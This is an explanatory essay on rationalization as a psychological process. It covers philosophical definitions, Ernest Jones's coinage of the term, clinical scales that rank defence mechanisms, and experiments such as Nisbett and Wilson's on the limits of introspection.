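# Rationalization: how people use reasoning to avoid facing their own feelings and mistakes

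## What rationalization is and where the idea came from

Rationalization is the search for good-sounding reasons for a belief, feeling or act that really has some other cause, often one the person would rather not admit. People who rationalize are not lying, because they believe their reasons, at least for the moment. Psychoanalysts gave the word this meaning early in the twentieth century. Psychologists have since studied it in experiments, and philosophers have tried to explain what makes it bad reasoning.

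In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, the philosophers Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) give the example of Dana, who buys a newspaper and gets a $20 bill in her change instead of a $1 bill. She notices at once and feels lucky. She then thinks of reasons to keep the money. She tells herself that a man who can't give correct change shouldn't be selling newspapers. She also recalls that a couple of the papers he sold her last week were wet, and decides that she has been overpaying him and this makes them even. She adds that almost everyone keeps the money when a mistake goes their way. If Dana had seen a stranger keep the same bill, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

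### The parts of the definition

Dana starts with the conclusion she favours, that she may keep quiet about the mistake. Schwitzgebel and Ellis hold that what a person rationalizes is always a belief or something close to one, such as a judgment or an expressed opinion. On their view, someone who rationalizes an act is rationalizing a belief about it, for instance that it was permissible or wasn't foolish.

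Dana favours that conclusion because she wants the money. Schwitzgebel and Ellis call such an influence a distorting factor, meaning something that makes a person favour a conclusion without being evidence for it. Dana's wish for the $19 has no bearing on whether she may keep it. Their other examples include racial bias, loyalty to the home team, overcommitment to what one said yesterday and an aversion to admitting wrongdoing.

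The same wish then makes her look for a justification and lowers the standard it has to meet. Two damp newspapers are hardly worth $19, and she doesn't know what almost everyone does with extra change, but neither problem stops her from accepting the justification.

Finally, the reasons Dana settles on leave out the distorting factor, which is that she wants the money. If she had thought "I'm keeping this because I'd like to have it", she would have been selfish but clear-headed about it.

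Factors other than greed can also distort reasoning. In a blog post written while he and Ellis were working out their definition, Schwitzgebel describes a woman named Adrian who tells an embarrassing story about her friend Bryan in a toast at his wedding. Bryan takes her aside afterwards and says she promised him months ago not to tell it. She had forgotten the promise but now remembers it. She thinks that toasts are for embarrassing the groom, and that Bryan is too uptight and a little embarrassment among friends will help him relax. These thoughts appeal to her because she doesn't want to have wronged him. In another case in the 2016 paper, the factor is distaste. Mitchell, a graduate student who can't stand Kant's prose, seizes on the first harsh critique of Kant he finds. He would happily swap it for a different harsh critique, and he never looks at a charitable one.

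Many cases are less clear than these. Schwitzgebel and Ellis imagine Miguel, who has a decent reason for a belief and would hold it weakly on that reason alone, but holds it a bit more firmly because he also likes it. They see no sharp line between Miguel and Dana. Cases are also unclear when a person has thought about the question before and once accepted the conclusion on other grounds. Schwitzgebel and Ellis concede that it is often hard to tell how far someone has rationalized, even in one's own case. The two what-if tests they propose are signs of rationalization rather than part of its definition.

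### What rationalization is not

A deliberate lie isn't rationalization. If Dana told the seller that she hadn't looked at the bill, she would be knowingly deceiving him. Schwitzgebel and Ellis require only a low level of sincerity, meaning that the person must accept, at least weakly and for a time, that the reasons really support the belief. It can be rationalization whether she offers the reasons to other people or only to herself.

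Looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion, known as post hoc reasoning, is not wrong in itself. Suppose an ice cream manufacturers' group publishes a study showing that eating large amounts of ice cream adds three years to life. A sensible reader decides that the study must be flawed and then looks for the flaw. She may even settle on a particular flaw on fairly light evidence, but she has good grounds for her suspicion, and nothing is distorting her reasoning.

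This point caused trouble for Schwitzgebel's earlier definition, which had four conditions: a person believes something; she tries to justify it so that the belief will appear rational; she comes to accept some justification as her grounds; and the causes of her belief are very different from those grounds. One reader of the post objected with the case of a mathematician who already believes a claim, looks for an argument that her colleagues will accept, follows a minor hunch and finds a good one. All four conditions seem to hold, yet nobody would accuse her of rationalizing. Another reader made a similar point about scientists, who may justify a theory by evidence that played no part in their first accepting it. Schwitzgebel replied to the point about scientists that once a person accepts a proper justification as compelling, it becomes a new cause of the belief. The same reply would cover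 the mathematician, though it depends heavily on knowing which causes are active at a given moment. The 2016 definition handles her case more simply, because it depends on what shaped her search. If she followed a hunch and then tested it fairly, she was not rationalizing.

"Post hoc" can also mislead about timing, because the reasons come after the conclusion but may well come before the act. *Antecedent rationalization* (2020), a commentary on the psychologist Fiery Cushman's theory that rationalization is useful, points out that people struggling with an urge to do something they think unwise are good at adopting half-beliefs that would make it wise. A man on a diet who decides that he has earned a dessert usually decides this before he orders. His reasoning still fits the definition, since he already favours the conclusion that he may have the dessert.

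Wishful thinking is one of several processes that overlap with rationalization. It means believing something because one would like it to be true, and it does not require reasons. A gambler may just feel that his number is coming up. If he then builds a case for that belief, he is also rationalizing. Rationalization can occur without wishful thinking, because it can start from habit, disgust or loyalty rather than from a wish that something be true.

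In denial, a person refuses to take in the unwelcome fact itself. Adrian would be in denial if she insisted that she had never made Bryan a promise. Instead, she admits that she made it and argues about how much it matters.

Confabulation is harder to separate from rationalization. It means sincerely giving a false explanation of one's own behaviour, with or without a motive to protect oneself. The best-known cases come from the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients, in whom surgeons had cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. These patients gave confident, mistaken accounts of why they had just done something. When a reader raised these cases, Schwitzgebel called them excellent examples of rationalization, though he had doubts about Gazzaniga's methods. They fit his earlier definition, because the stated grounds differ greatly from the real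 causes. It is doubtful that they fit the 2016 definition, because such a patient may have no stake in any particular explanation and so nothing to distort the search for one. The later definition is better here, because people can guess wrongly about the causes of their own behaviour without being biased towards a conclusion.

Schwitzgebel and Ellis set aside two other uses of the word, neither of which implies criticism. In 1963, the philosopher Donald Davidson used "rationalization" for any explanation of an act that gives the agent's reason for doing it, such as that a man flipped a switch because he wanted light. Davidson held that such a reason is also a cause of the act. A rationalization in the pejorative sense fails as this kind of explanation because the reason given did not cause the act. The sociologist Max Weber used the word for a long historical change in which calculation,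 rules and efficient method replaced custom and tradition in business, law and government.

### Jones at Salzburg

Philosophers had described the process well before psychologists named it. Kant wrote in 1785 that people tend to quibble (*vernünfteln*) against the strict demands of duty and adjust them to fit their wishes. A century later, Nietzsche accused philosophers of presenting their heartfelt desires as the result of cool logic and defending them with reasons found afterwards.

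The psychological term goes back to Ernest Jones, then a young British doctor, who read a short paper called "Rationalisation in Everyday Life" at the first psychoanalytic congress, in Salzburg in April 1908. A journal published it that year, and Jones (1913) reprinted it as the opening chapter of *Papers on Psycho-Analysis*. He started from Freud's claim that many mental processes have causes the person neither knows nor suspects. Jones thought this was true of the large majority of mental processes in a normal person.

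Jones saw two ways in which people fail to notice why they act as they do. Sometimes a person thinks there is nothing to explain, as when a man who is asked why he wears a tie finds the question foolish. In other cases the person has a false explanation ready. Jones traced this to a need that everyone feels to give a "connected, logical, and continuous account of himself". Because no one will admit to having deliberately done something irrational, he argued, any act that might look irrational gets "a false explanation that has a plausible ring of rationality". He first proposed two names, "evasions" for explanations meant mainly for oneself and "rationalisations" for those meant mainly for other people, but then remarked that no sharp line divides them and that it might be better to use "rationalisation" for both.

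That definition comes from Jones's own text. Another is often attributed to him, in which rationalization is "the inventing of a reason" for an attitude or act whose motive is not recognized. The two agree in substance, but the second wording doesn't appear in the 1913 chapter. It may come from the 1908 version, since Jones says in his preface that he altered the collected papers considerably, or from another of his works.

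Jones's main example is a man brought up among Baptists. The man thinks it irrational to hold a belief merely because all his friends do, so he sets out to examine the evidence dispassionately. He is already persuaded without realizing it and needs only the slightest pretext. Afterwards he credits the overwhelming evidence and takes offence at the suggestion that he believes because his father did. A man from a Catholic family hears the same arguments and rejects them with scorn. Jones argued that upbringing works indirectly here, by making some arguments look more reasonable than they otherwise would. This is very close to the biased search in Schwitzgebel and Ellis's definition, which came a century later. The example also shows what Jones meant by "false". The man is mistaken about how he came to accept the Baptist position, even if the arguments for it are sound.

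Jones's other main example concerns his own profession. For centuries, he wrote, doctors had treated hysteria with valerian and other foul-smelling drugs because they believed that a wandering womb caused the illness and that the smell would drive it back into place. Doctors kept prescribing the drugs after they had abandoned the theory. Neurology teachers, who had to give their students some reason for the treatment, said that the drugs were "antispasmodics", and manufacturers sugar-coated the pills to hide the taste. Some authorities marvelled that the ancients had found such a useful treatment through such an absurd theory.

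These are illustrations, and Jones offered no counts or comparisons. His method also has a worse weakness. He held that when a person finds a belief too obvious to investigate and resists investigation, we are right to suspect that the belief has a hidden and unacceptable origin. By that rule, the Baptist's angry denial counts as support for Jones's account of him, and it is hard to see what the man could say that would count against it. Jones also used the idea against his opponents, listing "rationalisations" in the preface among the ways people resist psychoanalysis. Some of those critics may have been rationalizing, but showing it would have taken evidence about how they had reached their views.

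### The word and its reception

Jones did not coin the word. Merriam-Webster puts the first known use of *rationalization* in 1846, in the general sense of explaining something, such as bad behaviour, in a way that makes it seem proper or more attractive. A separate medical definition covers the narrower sense, in which the person's real motives are different and unknown or unconscious. Philosophers had also used the word for reasoning and judgment in general, as the American social psychologist Young reminded students in *The Mental Processes and Social Behavior* in 1927. Young mentions a suggestion that "irrationalization" would be a better name for what Jones had described.

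Jones gave an existing word a new technical meaning, and his colleagues credited him with it. Freud used the term in a 1911 study of paranoia. Freud (1929), in *To Ernest Jones on the occasion of his fiftieth birthday*, said that the Salzburg paper had given psychoanalysis "a valuable concept and an indispensable term". In *An Outline of Psychoanalysis*, a popular anthology he edited, Van Teslaar (1924) wrote that Freud first explained the habit, and that Jones described it in more detail and proposed the name. Analysts came to class rationalization as a defence mechanism, a largely automatic mental process that protects a person from a painful feeling, wish or fact.

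The meaning of the term loosened outside psychoanalysis. Young defined it in a textbook as giving "good" and "acceptable" reasons for one's conduct instead of the real ones, which is still the everyday sense. By the time Williams (1961) surveyed the literature in *A Study of the Treatment of Rationalization*, a master's thesis in speech, the term had become a catchword. Writers disagreed about whether the process is conscious, and about whether its defining feature is social acceptability or a person's need for a coherent account. Robert Oliver, who wrote textbooks on persuasion, estimated that rationalization made up perhaps 80 per cent or more of the thinking people do in reaching a decision. Williams thought the figure too high to defend, but admitted that this was only an opinion.

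Schwitzgebel and Ellis say there is no straightforward way to measure how common rationalization is in everyday life, because one would have to know what really caused each belief. Experimenters instead ask narrower questions, such as whether people who have just acted against their principles change their opinions more than people who have not.

Three statistical terms help in reading the answers. An effect size, written *d*, is the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations (a standard deviation describes how widely scores spread around their average). If one group averages 52 on a scale, the other averages 50, and the standard deviation is 10, then *d* is 0.2. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. At 0.2 the groups overlap almost completely. If scores follow the usual bell curve, about 58 per cent of the higher group score above the other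 group's average, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ.

A single study gives an estimate, so researchers report a confidence interval around it. A 95 per cent interval comes from a method that captures the true value in about 95 of every 100 studies. An estimate of 0.3 with an interval from 0.1 to 0.5 is fair evidence of some effect, but the same estimate with an interval from −0.1 to 0.7 is also consistent with no effect.

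In a preregistered replication, researchers publicly record their prediction, sample size and method of analysis before repeating an earlier experiment. Without such a record, a scientist who hopes for a certain result can try several analyses, keep the one that produces it, and then find reasons to sincerely believe that it was the right analysis all along.

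## How giving reasons keeps a painful feeling at a distance

Jones thought people rationalize because they need to give a connected account of themselves. Later analysts, drawing on Freud's theory of defence, added that a good reason can keep people from noticing a painful feeling.

Freud set out the theory in 1894, in "The Neuro-Psychoses of Defence", to explain the symptoms of hysterical and obsessional patients. He proposed that such a patient had tried to push an unbearably distressing idea out of her mind, and that the feeling attached to it then emerged as a bodily symptom or an obsession. At this stage he saw defence mainly as a cause of illness. He also believed for many years that pushing an idea away produced anxiety. In 1926 he argued instead that a little anxiety comes first, as a warning, and triggers the defence.

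His daughter Anna Freud extended the theory in *The Ego and the Mechanisms of Defence* (1936). Weber, Ehrenthal and colleagues (2021), in *Defense Mechanisms and Repressive Coping Among Male Breast Cancer Patients*, credit her with pointing out that defences can protect people as well as harm them. She looked at whether a person relied on several defences or only one, and how intensely, rather than dividing defences into normal and pathological ones. The psychoanalyst Nancy McWilliams, in *Secondary Defensive Processes*, counts both rationalization and intellectualization among the defences in Anna Freud's book. Anna Freud's example of intellectualization was the adolescent who talks brilliantly about love and friendship but shows no consideration for anyone at home. She thought such adolescents turned urges that alarmed them into subjects for discussion.

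### From envy to an excuse

Ellen rents a small flat and has spent years saving for a house. Her younger sister Joan buys one first and invites her to a housewarming party on a Sunday. Ellen feels envious. She also thinks of herself as a generous sister who would be pleased for Joan, so the envy makes her uneasy before she recognizes it. It then occurs to her that the Sunday trains are terrible and that she may be getting a cold. She sends her apologies and immediately feels better.

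In the analysts' account, the envy is the unacceptable feeling, the unease is Freud's warning anxiety, and the trains and the cold are the substitute reason. Ellen feels relief because she no longer has to feel envious or see herself as an envious person. McWilliams writes in *Primary Defensive Processes* that people who use a defence generally have both these aims without knowing it. They are trying to avoid or manage a threatening feeling, such as anxiety, shame or envy, and to keep up their self-esteem.

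The trains may really be terrible, but Ellen is wrong that they kept her at home, since she took the same trains a month earlier to see a friend. If Joan offered to pick her up by car, Ellen would probably feel worse, and would need another reason to stay home.

The excuse also has drawbacks. Di Giuseppe and Perry (2021) argue in *The Hierarchy of Defense Mechanisms* that people who refuse to acknowledge part of their experience fail to see their own role in a problem, and so never consider what they could do about it. Ellen thinks her problem is the trains, so she doesn't find out how much she minds renting or think to ask Joan how she managed the deposit. Joan may conclude that her sister doesn't care about her.

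Di Giuseppe and Perry point out that people also cover up caring or loving feelings that make them uncomfortable. For example, a man who drives for an hour after a storm to see whether his former wife is all right may sincerely say that he went to get his ladder back.

Ellen could also have kept her envy at a distance through denial or projection. Suppose a friend asks how she feels about Joan's house. In denial, Ellen would say that the house doesn't bother her at all and refuse to discuss it. She would give no reasons because, according to her, there is nothing to explain. In projection, she would attribute the envy to her sister, saying that Joan has always been jealous of Ellen's freedom and only gave the party to show off. Ellen could then think a great deal about envy without admitting that she feels it.

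If Ellen isolates the feeling, a defence analysts call isolation of affect, she can describe Joan's telephone call down to the price of the house and the colour of the kitchen, but in a flat voice. She may add that she supposes she ought to feel something.

If she intellectualizes, she talks about envy in general. She says, perhaps correctly, that sisters tend to compare themselves and that a house has become the main sign of success for people their age. Di Giuseppe and Perry note that people who intellectualize often speak of themselves in the second or third person, so that "I envied her" becomes "you do get a bit competitive". They add that people don't have to be clever to intellectualize.

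If Ellen talks about sisters, she is at least on the right subject, and a friend who asked "So were you envious?" might help her recognize the feeling. If she talks about trains, she would have to give up that explanation before she could admit to envy. This is roughly why clinicians who rank defences put intellectualization well above rationalization.

### Thirty defences on seven levels

The ranking goes back to the American psychiatrist George Vaillant, who followed people's lives over decades and argued that some defences are more mature than others. Perry turned the idea into a measure, the Defense Mechanisms Rating Scales, which cover 30 defences on seven levels. Vaillant's early glossary treated rationalization as part of intellectualization, one of the middling defences he called neurotic, but Perry separated the two and put rationalization three levels below intellectualization.

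At level 7, people face the problem and the feeling together. Ellen might admit to herself that she is envious, or joke about it without being unkind to anyone. At level 6 they stay aware of the idea but not the feeling. At level 5 they mostly feel the emotion without being aware of the idea behind it, as Ellen would if she found herself in tears on Sunday without knowing why. People using level 4 defences protect their self-esteem by belittling things or exaggerating their worth. At level 3, the level of disavowal, they refuse to acknowledge some part of their experience. At level 2 they see themselves or others as wholly good or wholly bad, and at level 1 they act on their distress without reflection or express it through indirect hostility.

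The table lists the defences and works through an example, an interview in which a rater has found 20 defences.

| Level | Defences | Number found | Level × number |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 7 High adaptive | affiliation, altruism, anticipation, humour, self-assertion, self-observation, sublimation, suppression | 4 | 28 |
| 6 Obsessional | intellectualization, isolation of affect, undoing | 5 | 30 |
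| 5 Neurotic | repression, dissociation, reaction formation, displacement | 3 | 15 |
| 4 Minor image-distorting | devaluation of self, devaluation of others, idealization of self, idealization of others, omnipotence | 2 | 8 |
| 3 Disavowal | denial, rationalization, projection, autistic fantasy | 4 | 12 |
| 2 Major image-distorting | splitting of self-image, splitting of others' image, projective identification | 1 | 2 |
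| 1 Action | acting out, passive aggression, help-rejecting complaining | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 30 defences | 20 | 96 |

Autistic fantasy means daydreaming instead of dealing with people or problems. *Change in Defense Mechanisms During Long-Term Dynamic Psychotherapy and Five-Year Outcome* (Perry and Bond, 2012) uses the hierarchy to follow patients through therapy. It scores autistic fantasy at level 3, although Perry and Bond do not regard it as a form of disavowal.

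Raters work from a word-for-word transcript of an interview or therapy session. They mark each place where the speaker uses a defence and decide which of the 30 it is, with the help of a manual that defines each one and explains how to tell it from its neighbours. A person's score for rationalization is the number of times it occurs divided by the number of all defences in the transcript. Overall Defensive Functioning, or ODF, is the average level of the defences:

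ODF = (7 × n₇ + 6 × n₆ + 5 × n₅ + 4 × n₄ + 3 × n₃ + 2 × n₂ + 1 × n₁) / N

Here n₇ is the number of defences at level 7, n₆ the number at level 6, and so on, and N is the total number of defences. In the example, the ODF is 96/20 = 4.8. In *Preliminary Reliability and Validity of the DMRS-SR-30*, Di Giuseppe, Perry and colleagues (2020) found an average of 5.00 and a standard deviation of 0.37 among 94 Italian adults, most of them students. A score of 4.8 is about half a standard deviation below that average. Di Giuseppe and Perry associate scores under 4 with severe depression or personality disorders.

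A single decision by the rater can noticeably change the score. If the rater decided that one of the four level 3 defences was really intellectualization, the score would rise by 3/20, from 4.8 to 4.95, which is 0.4 of a standard deviation in the Italian sample. Averaging also treats the steps between levels as equal, though the levels are only a ranking. Someone whose only defence was belittling others would score 4, and so would someone who used only humour and acting out, in equal amounts. The score measures the mix of defences but not how often they occur, so a person who seldom needs a defence can score the same as one who is defensive in every sentence.

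Rating transcripts takes a long time, so Di Giuseppe and Perry also describe a quicker method for clinicians. The clinician sorts 150 statements, five for each defence, into seven piles of fixed size, from 60 statements that do not apply to 6 that almost always do. One statement for rationalization describes a person who explains his own actions "far more than necessary", and another describes someone who points to other people's part in a problem to make his own look smaller. An experienced clinician can finish in about 15 minutes, but the resulting profile covers the whole session and does not show when the patient used a particular defence.

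The American Psychiatric Association included a provisional scale of defences in the 1994 edition of its diagnostic manual, the DSM-IV, and dropped it from the next edition in 2013. Di Giuseppe and Perry attribute the removal to the cost of training and coding and to a lack of empirical support for the theory.

### Rationalization and symptoms

If rationalization is an immature defence, people who use it a lot should be worse off. The evidence for this is thin, partly because researchers usually report results for a whole level of defences or for the overall score, rather than for rationalization alone.

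Researchers usually report results of this kind as correlations, which range from −1 to 1. At 0, people who score high on one measure are no more likely than anyone else to score high on the other. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation the two measures have in common.

Di Giuseppe and colleagues gave 94 adults questionnaires on defences and symptoms. Disavowal defences, the group that includes rationalization, had correlations of only 0.10 with general distress, 0.12 with depression and 0.17 with post-traumatic symptoms. The largest accounts for 3 per cent of the variation, and chance could easily produce it in a sample of this size. Level 2 defences had a correlation of 0.55 with depression. A higher overall score went with fewer symptoms (−0.54 with depression), but disavowal contributed little to that link. These figures are also weak evidence about rationalization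 by itself, since the questionnaire had four questions on the disavowal level and only one on rationalization.

Tracchegiani, Fontana and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,315 Italians aged 18 to 29 for *Profiles of Childhood Maltreatment and Defenses*. Those who relied more on maladaptive defences reported more maltreatment in childhood and more trouble with their sense of identity and with close relationships. But the researchers combined the defences into three broad groups, so the results do not show how much rationalization contributed to this pattern, if at all.

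One comparison that does single out rationalization comes from Weber and colleagues, who report that 145 newly diagnosed cancer patients used it more than a comparison group did, along with repression and suppression. Suppression, which means deliberately putting a worry aside for a while, is one of the most mature defences on the scale, so the patients had not simply shifted to less mature defences. Weber and colleagues also warn against reading the defences as a cause of the disease. The diagnosis itself may explain them, since it gives patients many painful feelings to keep at a distance.

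Brody and Costa (2020) give the harshest verdict on rationalization in *Rationalization is a suboptimal defense mechanism associated with clinical and forensic problems*, a reply to Cushman's argument that it is useful. Their evidence links rationalization with poorer emotional development and with antisocial behaviour ranging from shoplifting to paedophilia and murder. The forensic evidence is hard to interpret because people who commit serious crimes have more to explain than others do, and police, courts and prison psychologists all ask them to explain it. Offenders could therefore rationalize more than non-offenders even if the habit had played no part in their crimes. To show that it did, researchers would have to measure it before the offence, or compare offenders with people who had done something equally serious and did not excuse it. The link with emotional development is less open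 to this objection, but poor emotional development could also lead to rationalization, since people who find feelings hard to bear have more reason to explain them away.

### Asking people about their own defences

A questionnaire is much cheaper than a transcript, but it seems an odd way to measure something people do without noticing. For the rationalization item in the form that Di Giuseppe and colleagues tested, respondents say how often in the past week they justified themselves or gave "plausible explanations to cover up the real reasons" for a problem. Ellen, who believes her explanation about the trains, would honestly answer "not at all". Someone who answers "very often" must have some idea of the real reasons, and may be admitting to making excuses.

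The answers nevertheless agreed fairly well with the scores trained raters gave after reading transcripts of interviews with the same participants. Each interview lasted about half an hour. The correlation between the questionnaire and the raters' scores was 0.73 for overall functioning and 0.63 for the disavowal level, so at that level the two measures share about 40 per cent of their variation. When other raters used the quicker sorting method, the correlation for disavowal fell to 0.42.

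This agreement has several possible explanations. People may see through their own excuses within a few days, in time to report them. Raters may mostly notice the excuses that speakers are half aware of, since these are the clumsiest. General evasiveness may also affect both measures. Di Giuseppe and colleagues accept that their questions cover only the aspects of defence that people can consciously report. Giovanardi, Mirabella and colleagues (2021), in *Defensive Functioning of Individuals Diagnosed With Gender Dysphoria*, preferred trained observers for the same reason. The questionnaire is probably best at identifying people who have begun to notice their own rationalizing.

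### Whether an observer can know the motive

Observers cannot see Ellen's envy, so they can be wrong about her motive. In Di Giuseppe and Perry's description, a person rationalizes when a plausible reason takes the place of a motive that "is evident to the outsider". But Ellen may have stayed at home because she can't stand Joan's husband, couldn't afford a present, or had a cold.

A rater may mistake a patient's reasonable disagreement for a defence. Di Giuseppe and Perry demonstrate their method with a patient who complained about his girlfriend and justified his anger by saying that she put him under pressure and showed him little empathy. His therapist suggested that his reactions were a defence against feeling let down when important people were unavailable. The patient rejected this and thought the therapist was being manipulative. The ratings list denial, projection and rationalization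 among his main defences. They may be right, and he did become more reflective late in the session. But a patient whose therapist had misunderstood him might also reject the suggestion and feel manipulated, and a rater who trusted the therapist would score him in much the same way.

Defenders of the scales reply that the judgements can't be arbitrary, because raters working separately reach similar ones. They measure agreement with an intraclass correlation, which is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when their scores are unrelated. Trained raters of transcripts usually get above 0.80 for the overall score and for the seven levels. Giovanardi and colleagues checked two raters on six interviews and got an average of 0.76. For single defences, the correlation is usually only 0.50 to 0.60. Two raters will therefore generally agree on how much disavowal an interview contains, but agree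 much less on how much of it is rationalization.

This agreement is a fair answer to the charge that raters see whatever they like, but it does not show that they see the motive. Jones's neurology teachers also agreed with one another about valerian. Raters share a manual and common sense about how people feel when a sister buys a house. Students with no training in the quicker method reached 0.88 on the overall score, against 0.90 for students with six hours of training, so most of the agreement does not depend on special skill at detecting defences.

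The raters' agreement also covers only whether Ellen rationalized, because the score doesn't record what she was hiding. If one rater thought she was envious and another thought she was ashamed of being short of money, their scores would still match.

Better evidence would come from something other than the raters' own judgement. Di Giuseppe and Perry mention patients who break through a denial, feel ashamed of what they find and apologize to the interviewer. This is some evidence, but a patient can also come to accept a therapist's mistaken idea. Bodily reactions are harder to produce by persuasion. Weber and colleagues describe research on people who report little anxiety but care a great deal about making a good impression. Under stress, these people say they are calm while their heart rate and skin conductance, a measure of sweating, go up. These measures can reveal an unreported emotion,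 but not whether it is envy. Feldman Barrett, Williams and Fong (2002), in *Defensive Verbal Behavior Assessment*, first showed that raters could agree on how defensively people were talking, and then found that defensive talk varied with the person and the situation.

An experimenter can create the threat by telling half the participants, chosen at random, that they did badly on a test. The experimenter then knows which people have something to defend against. In 1998 the social psychologists Roy Baumeister, Karen Dale and Kristin Sommer reviewed research of this sort on seven Freudian defences. They found good evidence for denial, isolation and reaction formation, which means showing the opposite of a feeling one can't accept. They found none for sublimation, the turning of an unacceptable urge into a socially approved activity. Rationalization was not one of the seven, though writers sometimes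 cite the review as support for it. Social psychologists have mostly studied rationalization under other names, such as cognitive dissonance, the discomfort said to arise when a person's beliefs and acts conflict.

A rater may be right that Ellen was envious and still be wrong to call her explanation about the trains a defence. She may have guessed wrongly about why she stayed at home, without trying to avoid a painful feeling, and the transcript would read the same in either case.

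## Why people often do not know the causes of their own behaviour

Ellen knows that she stayed at home and that she thought about the trains, but she may be unable to tell just by looking inward whether the trains influenced her decision.

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, the social psychologists Nisbett and Wilson (1977) made the classic case that people often do not know the causes of their own behaviour. They borrowed an example from research on memory. A person asked for her mother's maiden name gives it at once, but if asked how she found it, she can only say that it came to her. Nisbett and Wilson thought that much of how people judge, like and choose is just as hidden from them, yet people readily explain why they like a friend or took a job.

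Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people draw these explanations from general ideas about what causes what. Suppose a man says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there. He may feel that he remembered the reason. On their account, he thought of a common reason people enjoy parties and at most checked that there was no obvious reason to doubt it, such as the presence of people he disliked. A stranger from the same culture would probably have given the same answer.

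People can still be right about why they feel or act as they do when the cause is easy to notice and an obvious explanation. If a stranger walks up and hits you, you will know why you dislike him. People go wrong when the real cause is easy to overlook or seems too trivial to matter. Nisbett and Wilson also accepted that people know their own feelings, plans and focus of attention better than an observer does, but argued that people can't see how one of these led to another.

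### Four identical pairs of stockings

In their best-known demonstration, Nisbett and Wilson posed as consumer researchers, laid out four identical pairs of nylon stockings in a shop and asked 52 passers-by which pair was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, perhaps because shoppers like to look at everything before they decide. When the researchers asked for reasons, nobody mentioned position. When they asked directly whether position could have mattered, almost everyone said no.

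People also attributed their reactions to things that had not affected them. In another study, students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. The researchers cut a description of the baby's messy crib from some copies. The cut did not change how strongly the scene affected readers, but 86 per cent of those who had read the description said that it had increased the impact. Students with the shorter version then read the missing lines and predicted that including them would increase the impact.

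People sometimes reversed cause and effect. Students watched one of two versions of an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. He behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Most of those who saw the cold version found his accent, looks and mannerisms irritating, and said these had made them dislike him. But his accent and looks were the same in both versions, so the dislike must have affected how students judged them.

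Nisbett and his colleague Nancy Bellows compared people's explanations of judgements they had made with other people's guesses about what would influence such judgements. Women read a long file on a job applicant, in which the researchers varied five details, such as whether she was physically attractive and whether she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk. They rated her on four qualities and then said how much each detail had influenced each rating. Other participants, who never saw a file, said how such details would influence them. The table gives the correlations across the five details.

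| Quality rated | Readers' reports and outsiders' guesses | Readers' reports and actual influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Intelligence | 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Liking | 0.89 | −0.31 |
| Sympathy | 0.84 | 0.14 |
| Flexibility | 0.77 | 0.11 |

Readers were right about what had shaped their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the actual influences. Most people know that a superb academic record makes a person seem intelligent. On the other three qualities, the readers' reports bore little relation to what had influenced their ratings, and the outsiders made much the same mistakes. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a correct explanation shows self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than the guess of an outsider who has heard a general description of the case.

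A false reason can feel true. Nisbett and Wilson suggested that people feel certain about a possible cause when it is noticeable and plausible and has few competing explanations, whether or not it had any effect. Experience rarely corrects them. An insomniac who blames stress can always find something stressful in his life, and if he sleeps well during a very stressful week, he can decide that the stress wore him out. People also dislike the thought that a well-informed outsider might understand them as well as they understand themselves, and they see bias in others more readily than in themselves.

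### Learning one's opinions from one's own behaviour

The psychologist Daryl Bem had already argued in his 1967 self-perception theory that people whose inner feelings are weak or ambiguous infer their attitudes from their behaviour and its circumstances, much as an observer would. Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, gives the example of someone who notices his own furtive glances and flushed cheeks and concludes that he is falling in love. Bem's theory is mainly about how people know their attitudes and feelings, whereas Nisbett and Wilson mainly studied what people know about the causes of their behaviour.

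In 1970 Bem and Keith McConnell had students write an essay against their own opinion. Students who believe they freely chose to write such an essay usually move towards the view they defended. Bem and McConnell asked these students to recall the opinions they had reported a week earlier. The students gave their new opinion as the one they had always held, whereas a control group remembered its earlier opinions accurately.

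George Goethals and Richard Reckman found something similar in 1973 among high-school students discussing whether to bus children between districts to integrate schools. Each group included a student who was secretly working for the researchers and had prepared good arguments against the others' position. Most students who had favoured busing ended up against it. They then recalled having opposed it all along, even though the researchers had told them they would check their answers against the original questionnaires.

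Bem's theory explains the results of these experiments without assuming that people have a motive to change their opinions. A student who sees that she wrote the essay freely concludes that she must agree with it, as a reader might. Psychologists still disagree about whether discomfort contributes to such changes of opinion. The experiments are also weaker evidence about self-knowledge than they seem, because they mostly test memory. Someone who has forgotten last week's opinion on busing may still know what she thinks today, and may infer her earlier opinion from her current one because she assumes her opinions are stable. Bem's theory is most convincing when people had no firm view to begin with.

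### Was introspection fairly tested?

Nisbett and Wilson admitted several weaknesses in their studies. They had deliberately looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although they were no better than the participants at predicting what would have an effect. Passers-by might have denied the influence of position because they didn't want to look foolish. A passer-by might also have truthfully named something that mattered more to her than position. The researchers asked their questions after the judgement, so the results do not show how well people could do if told beforehand to watch how they were deciding.

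The shop test was also unusually hard. Because the stockings were identical, no feature of the chosen pair could have been the correct answer.

Critics also attacked the statistics. One reanalysis of the job-applicant study found clear evidence that readers had some access to what had influenced them. The published correlations are unreliable in any case, because each is based on five pairs of numbers, one for each detail in the file, and a single odd result could change the correlation a lot.

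*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) raises a more recent, philosophical objection. It distinguishes the process of deciding from the psychological causes of that process, and argues that sceptics have treated failure to report the causes as failure to report the process. On this view, a shopper might truthfully say that she felt each pair in turn and that the last seemed smoothest, without knowing that its position had made it seem so. The distinction supports the view that people have a good deal of ordinary self-knowledge, but it helps less with rationalization, because the cause a person leaves out is usually of the kind that the shopper missed.

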